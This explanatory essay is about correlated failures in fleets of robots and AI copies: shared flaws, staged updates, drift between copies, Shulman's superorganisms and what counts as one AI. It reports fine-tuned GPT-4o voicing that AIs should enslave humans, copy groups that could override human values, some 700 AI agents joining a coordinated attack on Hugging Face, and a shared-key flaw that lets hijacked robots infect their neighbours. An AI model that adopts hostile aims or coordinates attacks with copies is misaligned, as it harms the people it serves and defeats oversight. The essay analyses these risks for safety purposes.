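Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that all the failures come from a single shared flaw, which some event triggers on 1 per cent of days. Each robot fails as often as before, but the whole fleet stops three or four times a year, which the average failure rate would not show.

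A faulty update can be such an event. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after just over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. A fleet of robots could be harder to recover, since some would have fallen over or stopped in doorways.

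Security flaws spread in the same way. In 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The robots used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who had extracted the keys from one could take control of others within radio range. An infected robot could attack its neighbours without an internet connection, so cutting a fleet's link to its server would not stop the attack.

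Having several copies vote does little to correct an error in their shared weights. Three copies that receive the same image of a glass door may all mistake it for an open doorway, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

### Staged release and varied models

A staged release sends an update to a few robots first and to the rest only if those few do well. If a fault appears on average once in $m$ robot-hours, the chance of seeing it at least once in $h$ robot-hours of trial is

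$$1 - e^{-h/m}.$$

Ten robots working 100 hours each, or 1,000 robot-hours in total, have a 63 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 robot-hours, but less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing one that appears once in 10,000. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, the rarer fault would appear about once an hour. A 95 per cent chance of finding it beforehand takes about 30,000 robot-hours of testing, or 100 robots running nonstop for twelve and a half days.

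Those twelve days are a drawback, especially if the update closes a security hole that attackers already use. The fleet also runs two versions in the meantime, and these may follow different conventions in a narrow aisle. A trial also covers only the conditions that occur during it. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts, and a trial during two normal weeks would have revealed no problem with them.

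An owner can instead run different models in different robots. If half the fleet uses one model and half uses another, a flaw in one model leaves the other half of the fleet working. This protects against faults that trials missed, but the owner has to train, test and maintain two models, and robots running different models may be worse at predicting each other. Running several models inside each robot and comparing their answers multiplies the computing and drains the battery faster.

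Different models also share more errors than one might expect. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. Language models also share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

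For most fleets, staged release is the better first step, because its only significant drawback is delay. Varied models make more sense where a complete stop would be disastrous, as in a hospital. Neither helps with a bottleneck outside the robots. In San Francisco, two kinds of car would have produced the same queue if both had called the same remote centre.

### How identical copies come to act differently

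Copies can also cause trouble by diverging. Two care robots may have the same weights, but one has a note from the night nurse to let a patient sleep, and the other has an instruction to give that patient medicine at six. At six, their directions conflict. Neither robot is faulty, and each would act as the other does if their notes and instructions were swapped.

Differences in instructions and memory are fairly easy to find and undo, because a person can read a note and delete it. Local training causes more serious drift because it changes the weights. If each day's training moved a robot's weights in a random direction, the gap between two copies after a year would be about $\sqrt{365} \approx 19$ times the gap after one day. If their surroundings pushed them steadily in different directions, the gap could be up to 365 times the one-day gap. These figures measure only the distance between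 weights, and a small change in weights can sometimes change behaviour a great deal.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selection of unrelated questions, the new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. These included the view that AIs should enslave humans, though the training data contained no such opinions. The original model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers. Robots learning to fold towels are unlikely to receive training data like this, but the result shows that narrow training can change much more than the skill it targets. An owner therefore cannot assume that a locally trained robot has kept its original aims.

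### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that copies could nevertheless trust one another far more than people do. He was writing about emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An organisation could choose one reliable individual, test it thoroughly and make thousands of copies. It would save much of the effort that firms and governments spend supervising people whose interests differ from theirs.

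Shulman expects competition to favour groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. An emulation that accepted deletion after a task could free its computer for a fresh copy, and the organisation could restore everyone from a saved version before their loyalties drifted. Such groups could outperform groups of self-interested emulations and grow as those groups shrank. He calls them superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies, where most workers never reproduce. He thinks they could help solve global coordination problems, but their unity could also make it easier for them to override human values.

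One objection is that each copy of a selfish person would want to keep itself running, not the other copies. Shulman answers that organisations would choose to copy individuals who cared about the group. Developers choose how AI models are trained, so they might produce concern for the group more directly, or fail to without noticing.

Resetting copies to a saved version erases drift, but it also erases what each robot has learned about its building. If the owner wants to keep the useful notes, somebody has to decide which ones are harmless.

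A robot also needs proof that another robot is still a copy before trusting it. A checksum, a short number computed from all the weights, can show that someone has altered them, provided that the robot's hardware reports the true value. It cannot detect a hostile instruction in the robot's memory. An attacker who captured one robot could easily use it against any other that trusted every apparent copy.

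Language models also provide some direct evidence. METR found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a shared attack on the company Hugging Face, so copies can coordinate, though not all of them do. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, identical models failed to divide up a row of balls, which suggests that shared aims would not be enough for good teamwork. Shulman's argument is strongest where an owner can test and reset the copies regularly, which is hardest to do when a fleet has lost its link.

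### What counts as one AI

Whether copies are "the same AI" depends on what "AI" refers to. The philosopher David Chalmers asks this about chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). One candidate is the model, meaning the weights, but it is a poor match for a single conversation partner because the same weights are used in huge numbers of conversations at once and may express a belief in one and its opposite in another.

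Chalmers prefers a unit that follows the conversation over the hardware itself, because a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines, and each machine handles many conversations. This unit is a virtual instance, or a thread of successive runs connected by a shared record. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs and desires. This leaves open whether it is conscious.

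If the same account applies to robots, 100 robots with separate memories are 100 units, even if one server runs them all. A central planner with one memory, together with the 100 simple machines it controls, is a single unit. A robot whose memory moves to a new body after an accident continues as the same unit. A second robot that loads the same memory starts a branch, and the two diverge further the longer they work separately.

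A critic could reply that the thread is too narrow. If every copy has the same trained tendencies, an owner who wants to predict a fleet's mistakes should study the weights. The thread seems more useful for questions about promises, memories and responsibility for a particular job. Neither choice determines whether the units will cooperate, since ants in a colony work together as separate animals, and a single person can make plans on Monday that conflict with the ones they make on Tuesday.

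### A minute, a day and a year apart

Whether instances stay coherent, meaning that they act on compatible facts, plans and aims, depends on how long they are separated. Suppose two hospital buildings each have a server and 20 delivery robots, and share one storeroom. The link between the buildings fails, and both halves of the system keep working.

| Time apart | Facts | Plans | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
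| A minute | A robot walking at 1 metre per second may be 60 metres from its last reported position | Current jobs continue, and jobs that need both halves wait | Unchanged |
| A day | Stock records and closed corridors differ | Each half has its own schedule, and both may have promised the same supplies | Same weights, but new instructions may have reached only one half |
| A year | Maps, software and security fixes differ | The halves may have learned different conventions | Possibly different, especially after local training |

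After a minute without a link, the robots only need to exchange positions and the state of their jobs. The main danger is an action they cannot reverse, such as giving a second dose, so it makes sense to require a lease or majority agreement for those few actions and let the rest continue.

After a day, the records are still easy to exchange. If each robot makes 15 deliveries an hour, each half has at most 7,200 deliveries to report. At 100 bytes each, sending them over the 5G uplink assumed earlier would take less than a tenth of a second. The physical consequences take longer to sort out. Both halves may have sent a robot for the last box of gloves, and one ward will go without. If the hospital banned robots from a ward at noon and only one building received the order, the robots in the other building have been pursuing an outdated aim all afternoon, even though both groups have identical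 weights.

After a year, exchanging records is not enough. One half may have learned to pass on the left and the other on the right, and one may have learned to put speed ahead of quiet because its nurses rewarded it. The hospital could reload the same weights and instructions everywhere, which would give the robots a common starting point but discard a year of local learning. Or it could train a new shared policy on recordings from both halves, which avoids the problems of averaging weights that have diverged. Before the robots worked together again, somebody would have to test both groups in the same situations. If one half favoured speed and the other quiet, the hospital's staff would have to choose between them.
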